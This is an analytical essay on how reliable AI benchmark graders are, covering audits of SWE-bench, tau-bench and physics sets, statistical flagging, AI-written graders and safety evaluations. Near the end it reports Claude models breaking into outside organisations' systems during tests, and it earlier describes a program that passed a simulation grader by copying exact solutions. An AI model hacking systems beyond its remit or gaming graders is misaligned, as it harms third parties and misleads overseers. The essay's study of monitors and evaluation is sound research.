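SWE-bench Verified was itself the product of an audit. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 programming tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 of the 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

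| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description omits | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that names the function something else fails before any test runs. In a task from the algebra library SymPy, the tests cover three faults that the original programmer fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

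The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks.

Neither figure is a share of failures. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which leaves about 95 failed tasks. If that model had failed all 82 flawed tasks, those would be 86 percent of its failures. But models sometimes pass flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one it recalled a detail from the project's release notes that wasn't in the task description. If the best model also passed 31 of the 82, the other 51 would be about 53 percent of its failures. Some of those 51 attempts may have been wrong anyway. Flawed tests could plausibly explain up to half of the remaining failures, but this is a rough inference that nobody has checked against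 the attempts.

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automatic filter analyzed the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

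The best model passed 80.3 percent of the tasks and failed only about 144, so these faults can't have lowered its score by 30 points. Even if all those failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the first count, or 105 of the 249 in the second. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. Repairing all the tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

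### Reading the failed attempts

To decide whether a particular failure was false, someone has to read what the model did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show how to do this on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They had results from 13 models and began with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks that the more capable agents failed more often. For each failed attempt, they gave two language models the transcript, the airline's policy and the stored answer, with instructions that amount to four questions:

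1. Did the benchmark mark the attempt as a failure?
2. Did the agent obey the written policy?
3. Did it reasonably do what the customer asked?
4. Does the stored answer conflict with the policy or the database, or assume one reading of an ambiguous request?

The models were instructed to attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the answers to all four questions were yes. The researchers then checked every task themselves and judged 25 of the 50 to be flawed. In nine, the stored answer violated the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the average chance of passing a task five times out of five from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

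Nearly all of this rise comes from the smaller denominator. The agents reliably passed an average of 10.4 out of 50 tasks (20.8 percent) before the exclusions and 10.0 out of 25 afterwards. Excluding 25 sound but very difficult tasks would have had the same effect, so the result depends on whether the excluded tasks really were flawed.

There is good evidence that most of the removed tasks were faulty. A team at Amazon independently flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, and 20 appear on both lists, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The retained tasks may still allow undeserved passes, since Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks.

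The language models were less reliable without a human check. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 flawed tasks, but also 12 that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the flawed tasks and 9 sound ones. Kirgis and colleagues would have overestimated the number of flawed tasks if they had relied on either model alone.

A full transcript doesn't always show whether the grader was at fault. Anthropic describes an attempt in which Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the stored answer. Whether the grader was wrong depends on whether the task was to serve the customer or to follow the policy as the airline intended.

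The 97 percent figure comes from physicists who regraded questions in their own fields. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted failures on six benchmarks into errors by the model, the grader and the benchmark. On three sets of questions from public sources such as textbooks and examinations, they attributed 148 of 152 failures to the grader or the benchmark. In one of these failures, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the expected answer was √6*P*/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader compared their form and gave no credit.

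On those three sets, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. A strong model rarely fails a sound textbook question every time, so most of the questions selected this way are faulty. The 97 percent is therefore good evidence that the model had few consistent weaknesses on this material, but a poor estimate of how often graders are wrong about failures in general.

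This selection can also inflate corrected scores. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. Removing 86 questions on which a model scored zero would by itself raise a score of 47.3 percent to 82 percent. The removals may well have been justified, but Ansari and colleagues did not look for similar flaws in questions the model had answered correctly.

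The selection may favour GPT-5.6-Sol, since its failures determined which questions the physicists examined. GPT-5.6-Sol led two rival models on one of the three public sets before the corrections and on all three afterwards.

Their result on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, depends less on removing questions. The published score for GPT-5.6-Sol was 32.3 percent on 70 problems. The physicists had no access to the official answers, so they worked out their own for 56 of the problems. Before they changed any question, the model scored 82.6 percent against these answers. Even if it had failed all 14 other problems, it would have scored about 66 percent on the full set, so most of the gap must come from the answers or the way the two graders compared them.

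### Statistical flags

Reading every attempt is slow, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for questions with odd results across many models. They start from the assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score sums up its ability. Together with the assumption that answers to different questions are otherwise independent, this implies the Rasch model from educational testing. If *θ* is a model's ability and *z* is a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

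1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *z*)).

If we assume that a more able model has a better chance on every question, then models that get any one question right should also tend to get the others right and have a higher total score. If better models fail a question more often than worse ones, the assumption does not hold for that question and an expert should review it.

If four models score 90, 80, 60 and 50 on a test, and only the two weakest pass a certain question, the correlation between passing that question and the total score is −0.95. A grading fault can easily cause such a negative correlation. On one question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalised models that wrote prices the way the question did. On a question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, a request for an unflattering story used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models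 that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks.

Experts checked the 50 questions flagged as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the flags worked best, 42 of the 50 (84 percent) were flawed. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article about the research, presents 84 percent as the result for all nine. It also reports that about 5 percent of benchmarks are invalid, but the paper's figure is 5 percent of the questions in GSM8K.

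The 84 percent measures how often the flags were right, not how common flaws are, because the experts reviewed only the most suspicious questions. A smaller check of the first 100 questions in GSM8K gives a better idea of that rate. About 30 were invalid, and grading faults accounted for 93 percent of those. Earlier reviewers, who looked only for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. So on this benchmark, someone who read the questions without checking how the grader treated real answers would have missed most of the problems.

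The method needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, which few new agent benchmarks can supply. A question can also look suspicious because it tests a different skill from the rest. More seriously, the method can't detect a fault that affects every model. If a grader rejects every answer, the results don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. A simpler rule can catch such faults because, according to Anthropic, a task that a frontier model never passes in many attempts is usually broken.

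### What a random, blinded audit would add

The audits differ so much in what they examined that their figures shouldn't be averaged.

| Audit | What the auditors examined | Not the model's fault |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | All failures by a model that passed 15% | 6% of failures |
| Dong and colleagues | A random sample of failures | 15% of failures |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks that one model often failed | 59% of tasks |
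| CORE-Bench | Failures by an agent that passed 78% | about 80% of failures |
| Ansari and colleagues, public sets | Questions one model failed every time | 97% of cases |

The most useful single figure for agents that operate websites and desktop software is 15 percent, from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew 150 failed attempts at random, within fixed quotas, from five benchmarks and judged that 23 had been wrongly counted against the agent (15.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.4 to 22.0). In 16 cases the grader had rejected valid work, and in seven the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The rate ranged from none of 24 failures on WorkArena to five of 23 on WebArena, but these samples are too small to rank the benchmarks.

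Two language models judged all 150 attempts, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. The judges worked separately, but they all knew that the benchmark had failed every attempt in the sample. On the 104 shared attempts, their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 percent, so the choice of judge mattered about as much as which attempts happened to be sampled. Without screenshots, one language model found eight cases of rejected valid work instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten.

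Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, checked passes as well as failures. At Meta, they drew 30 tasks at random from about 600 in their internal coding benchmarks, ran two models on them, and had engineers rate the grader's 58 verdicts. The engineers called 40 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. All five wrong verdicts were failures, on tasks whose descriptions left out details that the grader expected. These five make up 9 percent of all verdicts, so they must be a larger share of the failures. If half the verdicts were failures, that share would be 17 percent. The engineers read the grader's reasoning before rating each verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

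*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a system of the same name that checks the work of computer-using agents. The system disagreed with the benchmark on 81 of 814 recorded attempts, and a language model from another family then judged those 81 without seeing either verdict. In a test on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false passes turned out to be mistakes by the official grader. Because this method only examines disagreements, it can't find cases where both graders made the same mistake.

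None of these teams combined a random sample of both kinds of verdict with judges who did not know the original result. Hiding the result matters because a judge who knows that an attempt failed may look for excuses or, like the engineers who read the grader's reasoning, accept that reasoning too readily. Mixing in ordinary cases matters for the same reason. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers reviewed 286 flagged tasks, and "not broken" was not their most common label for any of them. They reviewed no unflagged tasks, so nobody knows how many of those they would also have called broken.

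An audit also has to include passes to show whether a score is too low. Let *R* be the reported score, *u* the share of passes that are undeserved and *v* the share of failures that are false. Then

*p* = *R*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *R*)*v*

*f* = (1 − *R*)*v* / *p*.

Suppose the reported score is 60 percent and 15 percent of the failures are false. If every pass is deserved, the true share of correct attempts is 66 percent, so the score is six points too low. But if 10 percent of the passes are undeserved, the errors cancel and the true share is 60 percent, the same as the score. Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their 15 percent is compatible with either result.

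Such an audit would take a lot of work. To estimate a share of about 15 percent to within 3 points, auditors would need to examine roughly 550 failures, plus a separate sample of passes. They would also have to agree in advance on how to count arguable verdicts, which outnumbered clearly wrong ones 13 to 5 in the sample that Shahidi and colleagues drew.

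## Graders written by AI models, and checks on them

People wrote the graders for most well-known AI benchmarks, whereas programs, many of them using language models, wrote the fuzz harnesses with the worst false-alarm rates. It is fairer to compare those harnesses with graders that a model writes from a task description. According to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), developers want such graders because most tasks collected from real-world use come without one, and writing one by hand is slow and expensive.

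### How often generated graders are wrong

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write graders for 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. Each model received the instruction and environment that an agent would get, but no reference solution. The researchers then ran the graders on 4,993 hidden attempts, which included correct solutions, unusual but valid ones, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the grader. Four of the models did as follows:

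| Model that wrote the graders | Correct attempts accepted | Incorrect attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% |

All 19 models wrote graders that were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. A generated grader's usual mistake is therefore to fail good work, which corresponds to a false alarm from a generated fuzz harness.

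The rates of false alarms are also roughly comparable. GPT-6-astra's graders had the best overall score in this comparison, but they failed to accept about 33 percent of correct attempts. If half of an agent's attempts are correct, about 26 percent of the failures reported by such a grader would be false. If 80 percent are correct, about 58 percent would be false. Both calculations are inferences from the table and count a missing verdict as a wrong one. In QuartetFuzz's search for new bugs, harness errors caused 54 percent of the crashes.

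A grader written by an AI model tends to accept either nearly all correct work or none of it. In a separate batch written by GPT-6-astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 graders rejected every attempt they graded, and these produced at least 93 percent of the false failures. By a rough calculation, the remaining graders wrongly failed 2 to 4 percent of correct attempts.

A single wrong condition can make a grader reject every correct solution. For a task in a simulated bank, GPT-6-astra wrote a grader with a list of permitted tools, but left out a harmless one that looks up a customer's past disputes. The grader treated any use of that tool as a violation and failed all nine correct solutions. The model had tried the grader on its own sample solution, but the sample didn't use the tool. The trial also never finished, because the model had run out of its allotted runs in the environment.

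Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty graders to conditions like this. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that its own mistaken condition allowed. In the other eight, no correct solution had passed in the model's tests. QuartetFuzz's probes have a similar weakness.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve AI-written graders with Veritas, a tool that tells the model what evidence the grader will receive and gives it a library of domain rules and nine principles for writing fair checks. Its graders agreed with official verdicts more often than graders written by seven general-purpose coding agents using the same model. But on 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, Veritas's graders accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions, while rejecting 97 percent of attempts that did nothing.

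One of their examples shows how a model can infer a false rule from real data. A customer with silver membership wanted to use her full free baggage allowance on a basic-economy flight. Claude Code, writing a grader without Veritas's additions, saw that no existing basic-economy booking included a bag and concluded that the allowance was zero. The airline's policy allowed her one bag, so the grader marked a correct booking as wrong. With the additions, Claude Code found a rule in the library about silver members and set the allowance correctly.

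The two papers share three authors, so they are not fully independent evidence. *D3-Gym* (2026), by another group, reports a similar pattern. It compares generated grading scripts with human-written ones on 424 solutions to 50 tasks. The disagreements are mostly over solutions that narrowly pass the human-written script but fail the generated one.

Official graders more often make the opposite mistake, according to Zhang and colleagues. This may be due more to how people checked the graders than to who wrote them. A benchmark developer who runs a reference solution even once will notice a grader that rejects everything. Veritas has no correct solution to run. It sends a grader back for repair only if the grader crashes or accepts work known to be wrong, so repairs are more likely to make graders stricter than more lenient.

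### Twenty-eight defects, and an error rate near 1 percent

Two other studies seem to disagree about how reliable automated checking is. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which coding agents revive old scientific software or rebuild engineering programs from their specifications. While building and auditing its 23 tasks, the researchers found 28 defects in the hidden graders. Twenty-four made the grader fail correct work, and two made it pass incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

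Most teams don't record whether they first suspected the model or the grader, so this is unusually direct evidence that people mistake a grader's faults for a model's. It is weaker evidence about graders written by AI models, because Liu and colleagues used an AI coding assistant throughout the project but don't state whether it wrote the graders. The figure of 28 is also not a rate, and the split of 24 to two may partly reflect that people investigate failures more than passes.

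They also found faults outside the graders. The first runs of one model, GLM-5.3 flash, produced no code. The model could take half an hour on a single step, and the adapter connecting it to the scaffold sent nothing during that time, so the scaffold timed out after about six minutes. After they repaired the adapter and corrected an output-length setting, the model passed 7 of 13 tasks.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) measured a much lower error rate. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small software services from precise specifications. Then either a fresh instance of the same model or GPT-5.5 wrote tests for each service. A test counted as wrong if it failed on a reference implementation. Between 0.7 and 2.3 percent of the tests were wrong, depending on how the tester worked.

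At first the figure had looked much worse, because the researchers' own harness misused an API in the ordinary sense. It called every test function without arguments, but some of the tests were parametrized, which means that one function takes different inputs as arguments to cover many cases. All the parametrized tests therefore crashed on every program, even when the tests were good. They accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as wrong.

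The model that had written one of the services exposed the fault when it refused to change its code and correctly explained that the harness had called the test functions without their arguments. It could object, as a library's maintainers do, only because the researchers let it answer complaints.

Even a low error rate per test can produce an unreliable grader, because a program has to pass every test. If 100 tests each have an independent 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one is. Every finished program in the experiment was correct, but the tests from one set-up with a 0.7 percent error rate failed the program in eight of 15 cases, even with the parametrized tests working.

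The calculation is too simple, however, because GPT-5.5's tests had the highest error rate, 2.3 percent, yet failed none of the 15 programs. A test that is wrong about the reference implementation may still pass on another program, especially where the specification does not define the behaviour.

The two studies are compatible because Sion and April counted individual tests written from precise specifications, while Liu and colleagues counted defects in whole graders for complicated software. The accuracy of generated graders also depends heavily on the kind of task. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, generated graders accepted an average of 79 percent of correct attempts when they only had to check a list of tool calls, but 28 percent when they had to judge an agent's interactions or the state it left behind.

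### Running a reference solution

The simplest check on a grader is to give it a solution known to be correct. This would catch every grader that rejects all work, and so prevent most of the false failures that Yin and colleagues traced. But many of the tasks that need generated graders have no known correct solution.

A reference solution can fail for reasons other than a faulty grader. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, and 22 of them failed the tasks' tests. The team attributed the failures to its own set-up and excluded those tasks.

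A pass can also be uninformative. Liu and colleagues generated some of the expected answers by running their reference implementation, so the implementation was bound to match them. In a task about industrial controllers, its output came one step later than in the specification's worked example, and the check could not detect the error. Liu and colleagues recommend working out a few expected answers by hand and keeping them with the grader.

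They also added an "achievability probe", which solves each case by the method the specification prescribes and measures how accurate the result is. If a specification prescribes a method with an error of about 1 percent but the grader allows only 0.1 percent, a reference program that uses a better method would pass, while an agent that followed the instructions would always fail. The first use of the probe found four tolerances that the prescribed methods did not meet.

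A reference implementation may also be more permissive than the specification requires. In the study by Sion and April, two correct programs failed tests that required them to accept passwords made of characters that cannot be encoded. The specification leaves open whether to accept such passwords, but the reference accepted them, so the tests looked valid.

### Submitting known-wrong work

A grader that passes everything will also pass the reference solution. To detect that kind of fault, testers submit work they know to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues derive several test submissions from each reference solution:

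- An empty attempt, which should fail.
- A near miss, such as the reference with one step removed or one value changed, which should also fail.
- An equivalent, such as the reference with a harmless extra lookup, which should pass.

On some benchmarks they also delete one of the grader's checks and see whether any submission exposes the deletion. This is mutation testing, which Chen used on τ-bench's grader and Du and colleagues used on the GPU-kernel checker. The official grader for τ²-bench judged all the submissions correctly on 89 of 146 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss.

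Testing graders on work known to be wrong can also reveal faults in code that many tasks share. Yin and colleagues screened the official graders they planned to use as a standard and discarded 45 of 267 tasks. Thirty-five of these were Terminal-Bench tasks in which the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

This method raises false alarms mainly because altered work may still be correct. On Terminal-Bench and a related scientific benchmark, Zhang and colleagues altered the reference scripts or their output in 279 ways, and the official tests accepted 90 of the results. The researchers checked those 90 by hand and found that 75 still met every requirement of the task. Some of the changes had only removed a printed message. Without the manual check, those 75 would have been counted as faults in the tests.

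Another way to check whether a grader accepts wrong work is to give it a correct run of a different task, as *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes. If the grader accepts the run, the researchers treat the result as unconfirmed, presumably because one run may satisfy two similar tasks.

Known-wrong work can also help decide how many tests a grader needs. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes software that writes graders for programming courses. The software makes small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and works out how many random tests it takes to catch every faulty version. One exercise had nine faulty versions and needed 21 tests.

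These methods only catch faults that someone has thought to imitate. In one task from Liu and colleagues, agents had to write a program that simulates fluid flow. A 134-line program with no simulation in it copied the exact solutions from the specification and reported an error of zero. After the researchers renamed one field in its output, it passed every check, because the grader used the reported error instead of calculating it from the program's results. Removing a few lines from a real simulator would probably never have produced this program. Because of it, the researchers withdrew an earlier claim that the scores showed agents had written real simulators, although the three strongest models had written them.

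### Fuzzing the grader

Testers can also search for wrong answers that a grader accepts, much as a fuzzer searches for crashes, to find the grader's faults before developers train a model on its verdicts. Liu and colleagues cite Ray's *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) as work of this kind.

Ray starts with a task and its right answer, then generates many altered answers by rule. For a mathematics problem, one rule puts the right number in the working but gives a different final answer. A lenient grader and a strict grader judge each answer, and the program saves every answer that only the lenient one accepts. An engineer can then read those cases and add a check for each kind.

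The lenient mathematics grader, which contained deliberately planted bugs, accepted 83 percent of the wrong answers. Making it look for an explicitly marked final answer cut the figure to 23 percent, and a tighter rule for comparing numbers cut it to zero. In another experiment, a simple search using only the grader's verdicts took at most four tries to find a wrong answer that passed, in all 100 trials.

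These rates describe bugs that Ray chose and planted, so they don't show how common such bugs are. A test of existing open-source checkers is more informative. One checker, math-verify, accepted ten of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right value but didn't mark a final answer, so accepting them is a fault only if the task required a marked answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 but could read fewer formats.

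A third checker, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it could not parse any of them. Ray points this out and recommends reporting how many answers a checker could parse. A related weakness is that the main experiments on tool calls and code contained no correct answers, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Generated graders often do reject everything, so a fuzzing test for them should include plenty of correct work in unusual forms.

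### Comparing independent solutions

If several models solve a task separately, get the same answer and all fail, the grader is worth checking. This check needs no reference solution and can use attempts that testers already have. Liu and colleagues noticed that three models had produced identical figures for a foreign-currency calculation, none of which matched the expected figures. The reference implementation had multiplied by a scale factor that the specification never defined. The late output in the industrial-controller task was found the same way.

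Identical numbers rarely occur by chance, but they may come from a misunderstanding that the models share. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed in correlated ways. Language models trained on similar text may be even less independent.

Agreement among solutions can also lead researchers to blame the wrong part of the grader. In another case from Liu and colleagues, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The shape's outline crossed itself. The program that created the task had repaired the outline before measuring the area, but the program that graded the answers had not. The researchers now check that both programs calculate the same quantity before they declare a reference wrong.

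This method is of little use for catching false passes. If every model exploits the same weakness, or makes the same mistake and the grader accepts it, the grader passes every solution and there is no disagreement to investigate.

### Models that audit graders

A language model can also read a grader and look for faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model the task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings, and has it look for contradictions between them. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules. The grader searched the list for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. The benchmark's creators confirmed this defect and 11 others.

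Those 12 can't show how many defects BenchGuard misses, because they all came from the audit itself. A better test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24, or 83 percent, while the best single model identified 13. Requiring at least three models to agree lowered the number to 11.

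However, the 83 percent is weak evidence about finding bugs in grading code, because none of the 24 issues was in that code. Twenty-one were unclear instructions, and three were errors in the reference solution or answer.

The audit also produced many unhelpful findings. The five models reported 383, of which 272 did not match any expert revision. Tu and colleagues considered only 24 of these to be strong evidence of a further defect, and the 24 described five different problems. Most of the rest were general complaints about scoring, objections to reasonable scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent already had. Sorting them took less than an hour for these 50 tasks. The models' confidence ratings are not calibrated, so a person can't safely skip the sorting by keeping only the findings marked "confirmed".

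Zhang and colleagues tried to automate the sorting in an audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult professional tasks. They examined the graders of 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines of code. One model read each grader and reported suspected faults, and a program checked that the cited code existed. A second model, called the refuter, then saw only the finding and the source code and tried to disprove the finding. Any doubt counted against the finding. Where possible, the researchers then built a submission that should trigger the fault and ran it through the real grader.

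| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| The first model reports a fault | 723 |
| The cited code exists | 715 |
| The refuter fails to dismiss the finding | 158 |
| The researchers run a test submission | 70 |
| The grader errs as predicted | 36 |

The researchers tested 70 findings and confirmed 36, which affected 27 of the 82 audited tasks, or a third. Two findings were wrong, one test did not run, and 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks in the researchers' environment. Of the 38 findings with a clear result, 95 percent were right. The true share of tasks with a faulty grader could be well above a third, since it would be 62 of 82 if every finding that survived refutation is right.

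Of the 158 findings, 91 concerned grading that was too lenient and 29 concerned grading that was too strict. One grader for a data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to work that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another grader was too strict and gave zero to standard syntax for Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on computing clusters.

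When the refuter dismissed one of the first model's findings, its reason in 83 percent of cases was that the behaviour was intended or the severity was overstated. In only 4 percent of cases was the reason that the first model had misread the code or invented a number. But only the benchmark's developers can say for certain which behaviour they intended.

A second model is not always an independent check. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes an auditing model that reviewed work by a series of Claude agents. The auditor named a culprit in 62.6 percent of faultless cases where an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, but in 40.4 percent of cases with a real defect. Its verdicts depended more on whether an earlier agent had raised an alarm than on whether there was a defect. The refuter's instruction to dismiss doubtful findings probably protects against this but also discards some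 real faults.

The published results don't show how many real faults the refuter dismissed. Zhang and colleagues tested the first model on one correct grader and one with a planted fault. It judged both correctly, but two graders are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers dismissed 565 findings and do not report running test submissions for any of them. Lin and colleagues checked every crash that their fuzzing tool discarded, but checking just a random sample of the 565 would show roughly how many faults the refuter missed.

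## Safety evaluations: false alarms and false reassurance

A developer may welcome a false failure in a safety test, unlike in an ordinary capability test. Suppose a test measures whether a model can break into a computer network, but the scanning tool the model needs does not work. The model fails, and its developer may decide that the model needs fewer safeguards.

Safety tests are of two main kinds. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. A test of harmful conduct examines what the model actually does, for instance whether it helps with a dangerous request or takes actions that nobody authorised. It follows from these definitions that a grader's mistakes have four possible effects:

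| Type of test | The grader sees something that isn't there | The grader misses something that is there |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | False pass: the model looks more dangerous | False failure: the model looks safer |
| Harmful conduct | False alarm: the model looks worse | False pass: the model looks safer |

The effect of a harness fault also depends on how it is scored. In *The Epistemic Crisis in AI Safety Evaluation*, Wedd describes one batch of safety tests in which 53 percent of the records were infrastructure errors graded as refusals. With that grading, a model would look safe if it never received a request or its answer never arrived.

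The opposite happened in a joint exercise by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and elsewhere. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two agents in nine languages on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were harmless requests that an agent could handle carelessly, and on these an agent failed the safety test if it could not get its tools to work. In English, about 30 percent of harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. The harness caused some of the failures. A simulated GitHub search rejected syntax that the real site accepts, and translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. The agents' average pass rates, 46 and 23 percent, therefore partly measure whether the tools worked, and probably make the agents look less safe than they were.

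### Searching for rare misconduct

Judging from how they work, searches for rare misconduct resemble fuzzing more closely than capability benchmarks do. Someone looking for misconduct collects thousands or millions of transcripts and reads only those that a judge has flagged, much as a fuzzing engineer examines only the crashes. In both cases, real events are rare and each report concerns a single event that a person can examine. Two objections to the comparison with fuzzing are therefore much weaker here: that a score is an average, and that a benchmark has too few tasks to trigger rare faults.

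Suppose 2 of 1,000 transcripts contain real misconduct, and a judge catches both but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 998. It flags about 12 transcripts, of which about 10 are false alarms. Although the judge classifies about 99 percent of the transcripts correctly, about 83 percent of its flags are wrong. Treating every flag as misconduct would give a rate about six times the true one. The same arithmetic helps explain why PromeFuzz's precision fell so far on libraries with few bugs left.

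Real misconduct can be very rare. Anthropic reports that one kind of unwanted action by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. If the rate were one in 10,000, a judge with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the search ended with four incidents involving seven runs. Most of the flagged transcripts were not strictly false alarms, because the first scan looked only for internet access, but it flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of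 the seven runs.

Anthropic knew about all four incidents before this search. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three, but had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Finding the four again is a useful check, much like planting known faults. But all four came from tests built by one outside partner, so the check gives little information about how well the search would find other kinds of incident.

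A person can dismiss a false alarm by reading the transcript, but nobody normally reads the transcripts that a judge has cleared. Reading a random sample of them would help, but the sample would have to be large to catch rare events. If one cleared transcript in 1,000 contained misconduct, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

### False alarms with measured numbers

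In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) report measured error rates for graders of harmful answers. At Microsoft, they had people label 1,250 prompts and the answers two models gave. Each text received separate labels for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, giving 5,000 labels for the prompts and 5,000 for the answers. About 146 of the answer labels, or 2.9 percent, were for harmful content.

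A grader based on GPT-5 caught about 70 of these and missed 76. It also raised 233 false alarms, so 77 percent of its flags were wrong, even though about 93 percent of its verdicts were correct.

The same grader did much better on the prompts, where about 17 percent of the labels were for harmful content and 82 percent of its flags were right. Yet it wrongly flagged a similar share of harmless content, roughly 4 percent for prompts and 5 percent for answers. If it had been as accurate on the answers as on the prompts, about 40 percent of its flags on answers would have been right, because harmful answers were rarer. The actual figure was 23 percent because it also found only 48 percent of the harm in answers, compared with 92 percent in prompts.

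Almost half of the grader's errors on the answers involved educational or explanatory text, and alarming words triggered a similar share. An answer that explains why a drug is dangerous, for example, has to mention the drug. Another grader with the same weakness would probably repeat many of these mistakes.

Another grader, based on DeepSeek V3.1, shows that a total can be nearly correct even when many of the individual judgements are wrong. It flagged about 121 cases, close to the true number of 146, so it would have reported a rate of 2.4 percent instead of 2.9. But about 74 of those flags were wrong, and it missed about 99 real cases.

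People wrote the prompts to cover different kinds and degrees of harm, so the 2.9 percent is not an estimate of how often harmful answers occur in ordinary use. If harmful answers are rarer there, an even larger share of the flags would be false.

### Which way model judges err

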